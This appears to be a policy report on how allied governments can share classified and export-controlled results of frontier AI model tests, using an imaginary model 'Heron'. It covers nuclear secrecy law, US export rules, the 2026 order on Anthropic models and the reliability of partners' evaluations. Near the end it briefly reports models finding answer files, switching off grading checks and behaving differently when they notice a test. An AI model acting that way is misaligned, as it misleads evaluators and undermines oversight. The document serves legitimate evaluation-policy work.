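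Much less is public about Britain. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, on the risks of advanced models. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped with AISI's simulated network, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI therefore has partners who could run classified tests, but no published account describes such a test. Microsoft signed an agreement with AISI parallel to its American one, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The American agreement supports testing in classified environments, but it is unclear whether the British one does. It is also unclear whether scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, where Britain's warhead expertise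 is based, have tested a commercial model.

### Nuclear findings and the 1958 agreement

American law treats nuclear weapons information differently from other secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The government's position is that this information is secret from the moment someone produces it, without any official having to classify it, even if that person is a private individual who has never seen a secret document.

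In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the author said he had worked from public sources. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the Act covers information pieced together from public sources. If it does, a correct answer that Heron assembled from such sources could also be Restricted Data.

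The US Atomic Energy Act allows the government to give Restricted Data to another country only under a formal agreement. The President must find that the exchange will not pose an unreasonable risk to American security, and Congress has time to block a new agreement. A country receiving weapons information must also be contributing to mutual defence. Separate export rules cover unclassified nuclear know-how.

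Britain and the United States signed the main agreement, the Mutual Defence Agreement, in 1958. It covers warheads, naval reactors and nuclear threat reduction, and is the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The two governments exchange "Atomic Information", which includes Restricted Data, when they jointly decide that they need to for one of five purposes, including drawing up defence plans and judging what potential enemies can do with nuclear weapons.

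None of the five purposes mentions AI, but the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), signed in July 2024, records the governments' understanding that the purposes include "support of nuclear threat reduction capabilities". The Energy Department describes threat reduction as keeping nuclear materials from non-state groups and countering terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. A test of whether Heron would help a terrorist build a bomb fits that description well, so the NNSA could probably send its findings on Heron to London lawfully if both governments wanted it to.

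AISI might still not see classified test results. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' consolidated text, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom*, lets the sender specify which categories of people may see the information and requires both sides to use agreed channels. Those channels presumably connect defence ministries and weapons laboratories, but AISI is a civilian body. Its staff would need security clearances and American approval.

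The agreement would also let Britain use the findings only for defence plans, except where it specifically authorises another purpose. If AISI used a finding to press Calder to repair a filter, lawyers would have to decide whether that use was allowed. Both governments would have to review anything derived from the findings before AISI could publish it. If AISI wanted to warn Canada, the US government would first have to authorise the transfer or confirm that it had already given Canada the same information.

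The agreement also does not provide access to Heron, so British warhead experts who wanted to ask it their own questions would still have to get a copy or a login from Calder.

### Chemistry, biology and hacking

Other findings are secret only if an official classifies them. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, the official must be able to describe the damage that a leak would do to national security. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If Calder's own chemists discovered that Heron gives dangerous answers about nerve agents, the order would normally not stop Calder from telling AISI. If CAISI's testers made the same discovery and an official classified it, CAISI would need permission to tell AISI. A developer may therefore be the easiest source for an ally that wants to know about chemical or biological risks, but it cannot share Restricted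 Data this way.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. An official may not classify Heron's poor result just to spare Calder embarrassment, but an ally who cannot see the result cannot check whether that was the reason.

American officials mark a secret document NOFORN if no foreigner may see it, and "REL TO" followed by a list of countries if those countries may. They usually have to choose for each document, so a friendly relationship with Britain is not enough to release anything. If testers mark their notes NOFORN out of habit, somebody has to go back through them and decide what Britain can have, which takes longer than writing the report for release from the start.

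General security agreements set the conditions for exchanging classified information but do not oblige either side to share it. Each side promises to protect the other's information about as well as its own, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass it on. Many American agreements of this kind cover only military information, so it is doubtful whether they apply to the results of a biology test run by an office in the Commerce Department.

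Governments can also use channels between specialists. The Five Eyes countries share signals intelligence under a pact that Britain and the United States made in 1946 and later extended to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This is the most likely channel for classified hacking results, since the NSA manages the American hacking benchmark and GCHQ is the NSA's closest foreign partner. The five countries also cooperate on defence research, and might share findings on chemical and biological weapons that way. The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 already assigns sensitive reporting to Five Eyes channels. Findings sent through these channels would reach intelligence or defence officials first, and AISI only if those officials passed them on.

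All these channels follow the third-party rule, which is originator control between states. If AISI combined one classified American finding with ten of its own in a report, it would have to get US permission or remove that finding before sending the report to Canada.

### Why ten members cannot use these channels together

The Network has no security agreement that binds all its members, so each of the 45 pairs among its ten members would need its own. The United States has one with at least Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the EU, but it is unclear whether it has one with Kenya. Even with all 45 agreements in place, a member that supplied a secret would still have to release it to nine recipients, and a member that wanted to discuss it at a meeting would have to check that everyone in the room was an approved recipient.

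NATO solved this problem with a common security agreement, shared markings and minimum standards for vetting and storage. Four of the Network's members belong to NATO. The others could not simply adopt its rules, and negotiating new ones would take years. Members would also have to inspect one another's buildings and vetting systems, a heavy burden for small institutes that mostly exchange public material.

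A single government can instead relay information between others. In 2014 Japan and South Korea had no agreement on exchanging military secrets, so they arranged to pass information about North Korea's weapons through the United States. They signed a direct agreement in 2016, which South Korea nearly ended in 2019 during a dispute about trade and wartime history. The United States could relay information for the Network in the same way, but every exchange would then depend on American approval, and several members are trying to avoid that dependence.

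| Finding about Heron | What makes it secret | Likeliest route to Britain | Rest of the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer about warhead design | The Atomic Energy Act, perhaps whoever wrote the answer | The 1958 agreement | No route for most members; a few allies have narrower nuclear agreements |
| Detailed results on chemical or biological weapons | An official's decision | Defence research channels | One country at a time, where an agreement covers the material |
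| Score on the NSA's hacking benchmark | An official's decision | Signals intelligence channels | Canada and Australia by the same channels, others one at a time |
| Flaws in secret American networks | An official's decision | Probably none, unless Britain uses the same equipment | Probably none |
| Flaw in the hospitals' file-transfer program | Usually nothing | An ordinary warning | An ordinary warning |

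### An unclassified summary

The most obvious way around classification is to write a version of the results without the secrets. The NNSA has done this for a company, Anthropic. After attacking Claude in a secure environment for a year, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

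The NNSA and Anthropic still had to check the classifier without sharing the agency's secrets or the conversations of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed whether the labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms.

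These figures are less impressive than they look because the overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas harmful conversations are rare in real use. Anthropic was trying the classifier on a limited share of conversations by 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In that trial it did raise false alarms, flagging people who were discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic found that reviewing several flagged conversations together corrected the mistake.

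AISI could use a similar list to check whether Calder's filters catch the right conversations, but not to learn how good Heron's answers are or whether the NNSA found a danger that it left off the list. American officials would also have to approve the list for foreign release, since clearing it for an American company does not clear it for another government. The NNSA would have to limit the number of checks, because each label it confirms gives away a little information, and after thousands of confirmations a recipient could work out much of what the agency was protecting.

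### A pass or a fail

CAISI could send even less, such as a note that Heron had passed or failed the nuclear test. That would be quick, and British officials would at least know whether to worry. But they would not learn how large the problem was, what it concerned or what elicitation the testers used. If the threshold is also secret, as it is in the June order, they would not know what standard Heron had been held to, and would have to decide how much to trust the result.

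Sending a fail can be risky, because anyone who sees it learns that Heron is worth asking for dangerous help. If CAISI sent only passes, its silence would reveal a fail. It would therefore have to send a result after every test, through a secure channel and to the same few people, which removes much of the advantage of a short answer. A pass-or-fail result works best when the developer can still hold back or fix the model.

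### Separate tests with separate secrets

Two governments could also put their own secret questions to the same model and compare only the scores, so neither would need to release its questions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a comparable arrangement, in which the American weapons laboratories Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained a single model by exchanging its weights while each kept its own data. A memorandum of understanding covered how they would handle the data and transfer the weights. Their task was easier than it would be for two governments, since all three work for the NNSA.

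The scores would be hard to compare. If Heron got 60% in London and 40% in Washington, the British questions might just be easier. The 2024 tests of o1 had the same problem because each institute used its own hacking tasks. Both governments could reduce this problem by also running their secret questions on the same older public model and reporting how much better or worse Heron did. They still couldn't learn why their results differed without showing each other the questions.

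Neither government will type a secret question into a page that Calder can read, so Calder also has to put a copy of Heron inside a secure facility in each country. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system with Amazon that will support its AI projects and is the first with enterprise-wide authorisation to process Secret Restricted Data. The system might make tests of commercial models easier, though the agency did not mention them. Britain would need its own system. Few of the Network's members could take part in tests on nuclear questions. Only three members, Britain, France and the United States, have nuclear weapons, and a country without them should not be developing the expertise to write such a test.

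### Cleared secondees

A British specialist with the right clearance could work at CAISI or an American laboratory and see the questions, the transcripts and the marking. This conveys much more than a summary, because the specialist can judge whether the testers tried hard enough. British and American nuclear scientists have worked in joint groups under the 1958 agreement for decades. OpenAI planned a similar arrangement, in which researchers with security clearance would review how the national laboratories use its models in nuclear security work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

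The secondee's colleagues would get little of the benefit, because back in London the secondee could discuss the details only with people the Americans had also cleared, and might be able to tell AISI's director only that the American test was sound. AISI would also have to do without one of its best people for months. Calder would have to agree too, since the transcripts contain its secrets.

The host government could also end the arrangement whenever it wanted. When the June directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a British secondee testing either model in Washington would have had to stop, whatever their clearance.

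## Whether access for a foreign government counts as an export

The June directive, which would have stopped a British secondee in Washington from testing Anthropic's newest models, relied on export law. Congress and the Commerce Department wrote that law mainly for things that cross borders, such as machine tools and blueprints. If a login to a model counts as an export, Calder, the imaginary developer, may need a licence before AISI can use Heron, even if Calder, CAISI and AISI all want the test.

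### The ordinary rules

The Export Administration Regulations cover most commercial goods, software and technology in the United States, and they continue to apply to American items abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. BIS and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department, so one department runs both the tests and the licensing. Most of what the regulations cover needs no licence. An exporter needs one only if the control list, the destination, the recipient or the intended use requires it.

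In export law, "technology" means only information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing controlled technology from the United States to London is an export. Showing it to a British colleague in Washington is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. It also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A British visitor can therefore run a controlled program in Washington without causing a deemed export, provided nobody reveals its source code or other controlled technology.

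The regulations exclude published information, meaning information that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. The o1 scores that NIST put on its website are therefore outside the regulations. A confidential report to the other nine members of the Network is not published, even if many officials read it, so a government faces fewer export restrictions when it publishes a result than when it shares it confidentially.

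A licence exception lets exporters send many controlled items to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use. Among the Network's members, it covers the national governments of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. It does not cover Kenya or the EU's AI Office, which is not part of any national government. The exception also excludes items that BIS controls because of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it does not cover the test results most likely to need a licence.

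Information about software flaws is easier to share. BIS controls some technology for building hacking tools, but it exempts vulnerability disclosure, meaning reports to people who will fix a flaw or coordinate its repair. CAISI would not need a licence to tell Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about the flaw Heron found in the hospitals' file-transfer program.

### Arms data and nuclear technology

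The State Department's separate arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, cover "technical data", the information needed to design, make or operate listed weapons. The list includes some chemical and biological agents, so a transcript in which Heron correctly explains how to turn a nerve agent into a weapon could count as technical data. Releasing technical data to a foreign national counts as an export to every country whose citizenship that person holds or has ever held. If a British tester was once an Iranian citizen, a release to them is an export to both Britain and Iran under these rules, whereas the Commerce rules treat the tester only as British. Since September 2024 an exemption has let approved organisations in Britain and Australia receive much of this material without a licence, but it is unclear whether AISI is one of them.

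The Energy Department regulates unclassified nuclear know-how under 10 CFR Part 810, which governs American help to foreign nuclear programmes. A general authorisation lets Americans send ordinary reactor technology to a list of countries that includes Britain and Japan, but not Kenya. Technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel needs specific approval wherever it goes, and a test of whether Heron would help a bomb-maker is likely to produce answers about exactly those subjects. (Restricted Data is a separate matter, for which Britain relies on the 1958 agreement.)

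Both sets of rules exempt public information, but lawyers have not settled how the exemption applies to a model. Heron, for example, may work out a correct answer that isn't in any book, even though it learned each step from public books.

### The control on model weights

BIS wrote its only ordinary rule on AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mostly concerned chips but also controlled the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The new control-list category, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted any model whose weights were public. Exporters needed a licence for every country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and eighteen close partners, including Britain.

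The rule also covered weights that companies produced abroad with American technology, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. The department warned American cloud companies to be careful when training an advanced model for a foreign firm's American subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

The rule required companies to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The category stayed on the control list, unenforced, for eighteen months, including during the June dispute. BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), along with the provision on weights produced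 abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Sending weights abroad is still an export, but the control list no longer has an entry written for them.

### What the June letter ordered

In a letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The acts covered included moving the models between two foreign countries and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

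The regulations define "foreign person" to include foreign governments and their agencies, so AISI needed a licence as an institution, whoever its staff were. The term excludes foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. Anthropic's announcement described a ban on "any foreign national", which was broader than the order.

This type of order is called an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence for a specified export. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such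 as China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered Britain, Canada and Japan. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the models might reach foreign military intelligence, but he did not describe how they would be used. A wide ban would make more sense if officials feared that a hostile intelligence service would use customers in friendly countries as cover, though the reports of the letter do not mention this.

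The 2018 Act's procedure for identifying emerging technologies includes consultation between agencies and public notice. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order withdrawn. No answer appears to be public.

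Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had already sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, naming particular buyers in China. Lawyers found the order's reach unprecedented, since it covered every foreign person in every country. Mayer Brown identified two other new features. BIS appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, where the 2025 rule had covered only weights, and it treated remote access as an export. An export control expert told Reuters that the power over emerging technologies had never been used before.

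Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, exempted approved organisations and their staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and expressly covered deemed exports. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The exemption depended on a person's employer, so it might not have covered a British official on loan to an approved bank. The letter made no general exception for allied governments and left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

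The department ended that licence requirement when it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, but it did not disown the legal theory behind the requirement. Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company, had sued a week earlier because the order had cut off its developers in Canada, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. The company had dropped the case by 7 July (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

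### Is using a model an export?

The case against treating use as an export rests largely on BIS's past advice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS said that using software remotely on someone else's computer is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that merely seeing an item briefly, or having "theoretical or potential access" to technology, is not a release. Someone who queries Heron receives answers but never sees the weights, source code or design.

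A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An agency may ask Congress to clarify a power it already has, so the bill does not prove that BIS lacks this one, but it would be awkward for BIS to argue that it already has the power.

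On the other side, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. One argument for it is that if a rival can train a copy on a model's answers, a process called distillation, then enough answers amount to part of the model. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the law still does not treat showing someone object code as a deemed export. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering, which may be why officials worry about distillation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that the June order was partly a response to a China-linked group's access to Mythos. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said that officials never raised the matter.

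Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that an individual answer could be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This is the most convincing argument for control. If Heron writes out a controlled production method and an official in London reads it, the effect is the same as if an American chemist had emailed it. But the argument justifies requiring a licence only for certain answers, whereas the June letter restricted two whole models and did not mention answers.

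The argument about answers matters more for government testers than for ordinary customers, because AISI asks for a version with reduced safeguards, which refuses fewer requests for such information. Giving testers a login may therefore be lawful without a licence even when some of the model's answers require one.

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was published, because anyone could sign up for it. That argument would not apply to an unreleased model, and it is doubtful even for Fable 5, since the public could use the model but never got a copy to pass on.

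### Four cases

The table covers a case in which Heron is unreleased and neither the British official nor the French chemist is a US permanent resident. The last column shows how the wording of the June letter applies to Heron.

| Case | Ordinary rules | A letter like the one of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| A British official in London uses Heron on Calder's American servers | No licence for the login, if BIS's older opinions hold. Some answers may need one | Calder needs a licence |
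| A French chemist on CAISI's team uses Heron in Washington | The same, except that a controlled answer would be a deemed export to France | Calder needs a licence |
| CAISI sends a written report on Heron to Tokyo | Usually no licence. Passages on weapons or nuclear technology may need approval | Not covered |
| Calder copies Heron's weights to a British government laboratory | An export, but probably one that needs no licence | Calder needs a licence |

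AISI could avoid most of the difficulty by running its hacking tests over the internet from London and sending a small team to a secure site in the United States for questions about weapons. The deemed-export rule would still apply to the team, but a single American lawyer could check the few risky transcripts before anyone takes notes home.

The French chemist may learn more than a customer would, for example from Calder's description of its filters. CAISI should check whether any of this is controlled technology before the chemist reads it. Under a letter like the one from June, CAISI would also have to check its own software. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq (2026), a company may be making a deemed export if its internal tools pass a foreign employee's requests to a restricted model. The chemist might use Heron in this way, through the program that runs CAISI's tests, without ever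 opening it directly.

Lutnick's letter matters least for the report to Tokyo. It was addressed to Anthropic and controlled the models, not information about them. Export law therefore probably allowed CAISI to send AISI its findings on Mythos 5 even during the two and a half weeks when AISI could not use the model. Classification or Anthropic's contract might still have prevented this. Ordinarily, CAISI could send Heron's scores and a description of the method to Tokyo, and check the transcripts on chemistry, biology and nuclear subjects separately.

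Weights are the clearest export of the four, because the laboratory receives the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that remote use is an export but accepts that access to weights probably is a release of technology. Yet after November the ordinary rules are probably looser for weights than they would have been under the 2025 rule, unless another entry on the control list covers them. BIS could quickly change that with a letter. American re-export rules would also apply to the copy, so the British laboratory would have to check them before sending the weights on to Canada. If Calder published Heron's weights, nearly all of these questions would disappear, but Calder would lose control over who used the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

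### Information from Britain and the EU

AISI also produces findings CAISI would like to have, such as its biology results or its private jailbreaks. British export law covers technology sent abroad by email or any other electronic means. Britain's control list is much like the EU's and overlaps heavily with the American one, because the same international groups negotiate most of the entries. Neither the British nor the EU list is known to include model weights.

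The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, defines an export to include "making available" software or technology in electronic form to people outside the EU. That wording may reach further than American law, because putting a controlled file on a server that someone outside the EU can open may count as an export. It still concerns software and technology, so it is also unclear whether letting someone only use a model counts.

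Neither Britain nor the EU has a general rule on deemed exports. AISI could usually show an American secondee controlled technology in London without exporting it, though British law restricts such transfers if AISI knows the technology is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad. EU law can also require authorisation for technical help to a foreign visitor if the help is for certain weapons or military uses.

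Sending findings to the US government is usually easy under both systems, because each has a general authorisation that lets exporters send most listed dual-use items to the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia without an individual licence. These authorisations exclude the most sensitive items and do not cover exports to Kenya, Singapore or South Korea. AISI may not need authorisation, because it is part of central government and British statutes do not normally bind Crown departments unless they do so expressly or by clear implication.

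American and British export rules differ most on re-export. If CAISI sends AISI a controlled chemical method and AISI wants to quote it in a report to Canada, American re-export rules still apply to AISI in London. Britain does not generally claim the same power over British technology once it has reached the United States, although it can attach conditions to a licence. Britain therefore has more permissions to ask for than the United States, even if the two institutes send each other the same amount.

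British ministers have a power similar to the is-informed letter, which lets them tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence if it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses. They could also add model weights to the British control list. Google DeepMind is based in London, so such a rule could affect a leading American company. The history of encryption controls is a warning against it. Solicitors Journal (2026) recalls that in the 1990s the American and British governments, among others, tried to use export rules to hold back strong encryption, and failed once free versions had spread round the world. Developers can control access to an AI model on their own servers much better than anyone could control a downloaded encryption program, but that advantage will last only until open models catch up.

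### What would settle the question

BIS has issued one major rule on remote access since October, but it concerns chips. From 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, other countries under an American arms embargo, or Macau. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop such companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. WilmerHale regards it as a significant exception to BIS's earlier guidance that providing computing power is not subject to the regulations, and doubts that BIS has the authority for all of it.

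The rule does not cover a British official who asks Heron questions. It attaches the licence to the chips, which are plainly exportable goods, so BIS did not have to claim that the customer's use was an export. But it shows that BIS will regulate remote access while the Remote Access Security Act is still a bill. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so AISI and the developers could ask how BIS regards government testers. No rule, judgment or published exemption for such testers appears to have followed the disputes of 2026.

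A court could settle whether remote use of a model is a release of technology if BIS sent another letter and a customer sued and took the case to judgment. If the court ruled that it is not, BIS could not use the present regulations to cut off AISI's remote access. If the court accepted the government's theory, BIS could require a licence for any American model at any time. Even if the government lost, the White House could still ask developers to hold a model back, as it reportedly did in September without any legal order.

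BIS could also write a rule specifically for models. Mayer Brown suggests using the control list's temporary category for items BIS has not yet classified, with published technical limits so that developers know in advance which models need a licence. The rule could include a standing exemption for named government testing bodies, covering remote use of unreleased and reduced-safeguard versions, written results, and vetted staff of any nationality. The exemption would probably have to exclude model weights and weapons technology, and forbid the testing bodies from passing anything on without permission.

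Contracts can help in the meantime. According to Solicitors Journal, a government order often excuses AI companies from providing the service under their standard terms. AISI could ask developers to promise that, if an order arrives, they will tell AISI the same day and apply for a licence on its behalf. BIS would still decide whether to grant the licence, and a standing exemption would protect AISI only if BIS also agreed that a later letter to a developer would not suspend it. The existing exception for cooperating governments would have helped little in June, because Lutnick demanded an individual licence for every foreign recipient.

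## Whether one government can rely on another's evaluation

The June order stopped foreigners from using Mythos 5, but it did not cover written findings about the model. If CAISI had sent AISI a report, British officials would have had to decide how far to trust a test they could not run themselves. Regulators use "reliance" to mean that one authority uses another's assessment in place of some or all of its own, while still making its own decision. No government appears to have announced that it relied on another's test of an AI model. The nearest known case is from June 2024, when AISI sent the American institute its results on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither government has described what the Americans did with them.

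### Four ways to use a partner's test

Suppose CAISI has tested Heron, the imaginary model, and reports that it cannot break into a well-defended company network. AISI could repeat the test with its own login and staff. This is the most thorough check, but it needs the access that governments fought over in 2026. AISI could instead place a specialist with the American team to observe each attempt and ask for another. It could also review the transcripts, code and settings after the test. A reviewer cannot ask Heron anything new but can see whether the testers gave up early or the software failed. Finally, AISI could accept the conclusion from a one-page report, which would require a good deal of trust in CAISI.

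The right choice depends partly on what CAISI found. If the transcripts show Heron breaking into the network step by step, AISI need not worry about weak elicitation, because a poor test cannot give a model an ability it lacks. AISI would mainly have to check that Heron had not cheated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its 2026 guidance that models sometimes find answer files left in the test environment or switch off the checks that mark their work. A clean result is harder to trust, since the test may have been too weak to reveal a dangerous ability. A government short of staff could therefore accept findings of dangerous ability quickly and spend its time on the clean results.

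### What the receiver has to know

AISI would first need to know the exact model version. The name alone is not enough, since Anthropic released two different models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. AISI would also need to know which company's servers ran the model. According to the Network's guidance, two providers can offer the same model with materially different abilities, for instance if one compresses it to save computing power.

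The report should state whether the safeguards were on. If they were, some of Heron's failures may be refusals. It should also describe the elicitation, including the limits the testers set on how long Heron could reason and how much text it could produce.

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how testers count them. If Heron solves a task twice in ten tries, one tester may record 20% and another may record the task as solved. Both are reasonable, because an average suits a question about ordinary use, while a criminal may need only one success. Each score also needs a margin of error.

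Last, the receiver has to know how the test differed from real use. For example, the network may have had no human defenders, as in AISI's "Zero Energy" test. Models also sometimes notice that they are in a test and may behave differently, so the guidance asks testers to report any signs of this, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### How far scores have moved

The Network's exercises are the best public evidence on whether institutes get the same results. They all used models whose weights anyone can download or models that the institutes did not name.

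| Comparison | Result | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Three institutes, school maths, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Singapore 89.9%, Britain 94.8%, United States 96.4% | How the software read the answers, and limits on their length |
| The same three, reading comprehension, same model | Britain 73.3, Singapore 77.5, United States 82.7 | Only the Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and wrote detailed instructions |
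| Automated judge against human markers, chat answers in Japanese (2025) | Disagreed on 18.9% | The judge passed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help |
| Automated judges against human markers, agents in nine languages (2025) | Disagreed on 15% to 41%, depending on judge and language | The judges misread some tasks and were usually more lenient |
| One model, hacking puzzles, lowest against highest randomness setting (2025) | Score fell by about 39% | The model tried more approaches, many of them useless |

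In the maths test, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the Singaporean score rose to 96.2% once the three teams had corrected the error together. The gap in the reading test arose without any mistake. The American team had put more work into its prompts, and its score was more than nine points above the British one. Debugging cannot remove such a gap, and a partner who saw only one score could not have known that it existed. Both tests were also easy for the model, which leaves less room for scores to differ than a hard test of hacking would.

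*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Network's third exercise, which produced the fullest study of test settings. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models on 40 professional-level hacking tasks (Cybench) and 79 easier puzzles (Intercode). They gave each model ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time.

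Most changes to the test setup made little difference, which surprised the participants. In their main statistical analysis, neither changing the prompt nor removing one tool had a significant effect. Doubling each attempt's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, produced almost no extra successes. The choice of task set mattered far more. In one set of runs, the stronger model averaged 67.5% on the puzzles and 10.5% on the professional tasks, so readers need to know which tasks a "hacking score" covers to interpret it.

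That is encouraging for governments that want to rely on each other's evaluations, but the two models were weak by the standards of late 2026, and one of them often stopped long before its budget ran out. Stronger models can make better use of a long run. The Network's guidance cites AISI research in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks.

The number of attempts affected the results. On 57% of the puzzles for one model and 49% for the other, some of the ten attempts succeeded and others failed. Two institutes that each tried once would have produced different lists of what the models could do. The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts, so five is a useful minimum to ask of a partner.

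Seah and colleagues also found that faults in the test environment caused failures. A keyword search turned up signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong name for a file the models had to open, which alone caused four failures in ten attempts. Another needed a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. Two institutes using the same copy of that puzzle would get the same misleading result.

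The exercise report contradicts itself on how randomness affected two of the models. Its detailed analysis shows that more randomness hurt model E and barely affected model F, while its summary of key findings reverses the two. The summary is probably wrong, since the graphs and the statistical model agree with each other. A government that had received only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

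### What a second test adds

Suppose an institute testing a model with a dangerous ability fails to find it 20% of the time. This figure is an assumption, because nobody has published a real one. If AISI accepts CAISI's result, the ability goes unnoticed in 20% of cases. If AISI runs its own test, and its errors are independent of CAISI's, both institutes miss the ability in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases.

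In practice, the institutes' mistakes overlap. Suppose each institute misses an ability 20% of the time, and half of those misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a faulty puzzle that both took from the same public source. Both then miss the ability for that reason in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each institute must miss one time in nine to bring its total to 20%, so both miss by coincidence in 0.9 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1%, of all cases. In total, both miss the ability in about 11% of cases, nearly three times the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

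| What AISI does | Further assumption | Ability missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts CAISI's conclusion | None | 20% |
| Repeats the test with similar methods | Half of each institute's misses are shared | 11% |
| Does the same, and a third institute joins in | All three have the same blind spot | 10% |
| Reviews CAISI's transcripts | The review uncovers half of the misses | 10% |
| Runs a cruder test of a different design | It misses 30%, but shares no blind spot | 6% |
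| Runs an equally good test of a different design | It shares no blind spot | 4% |

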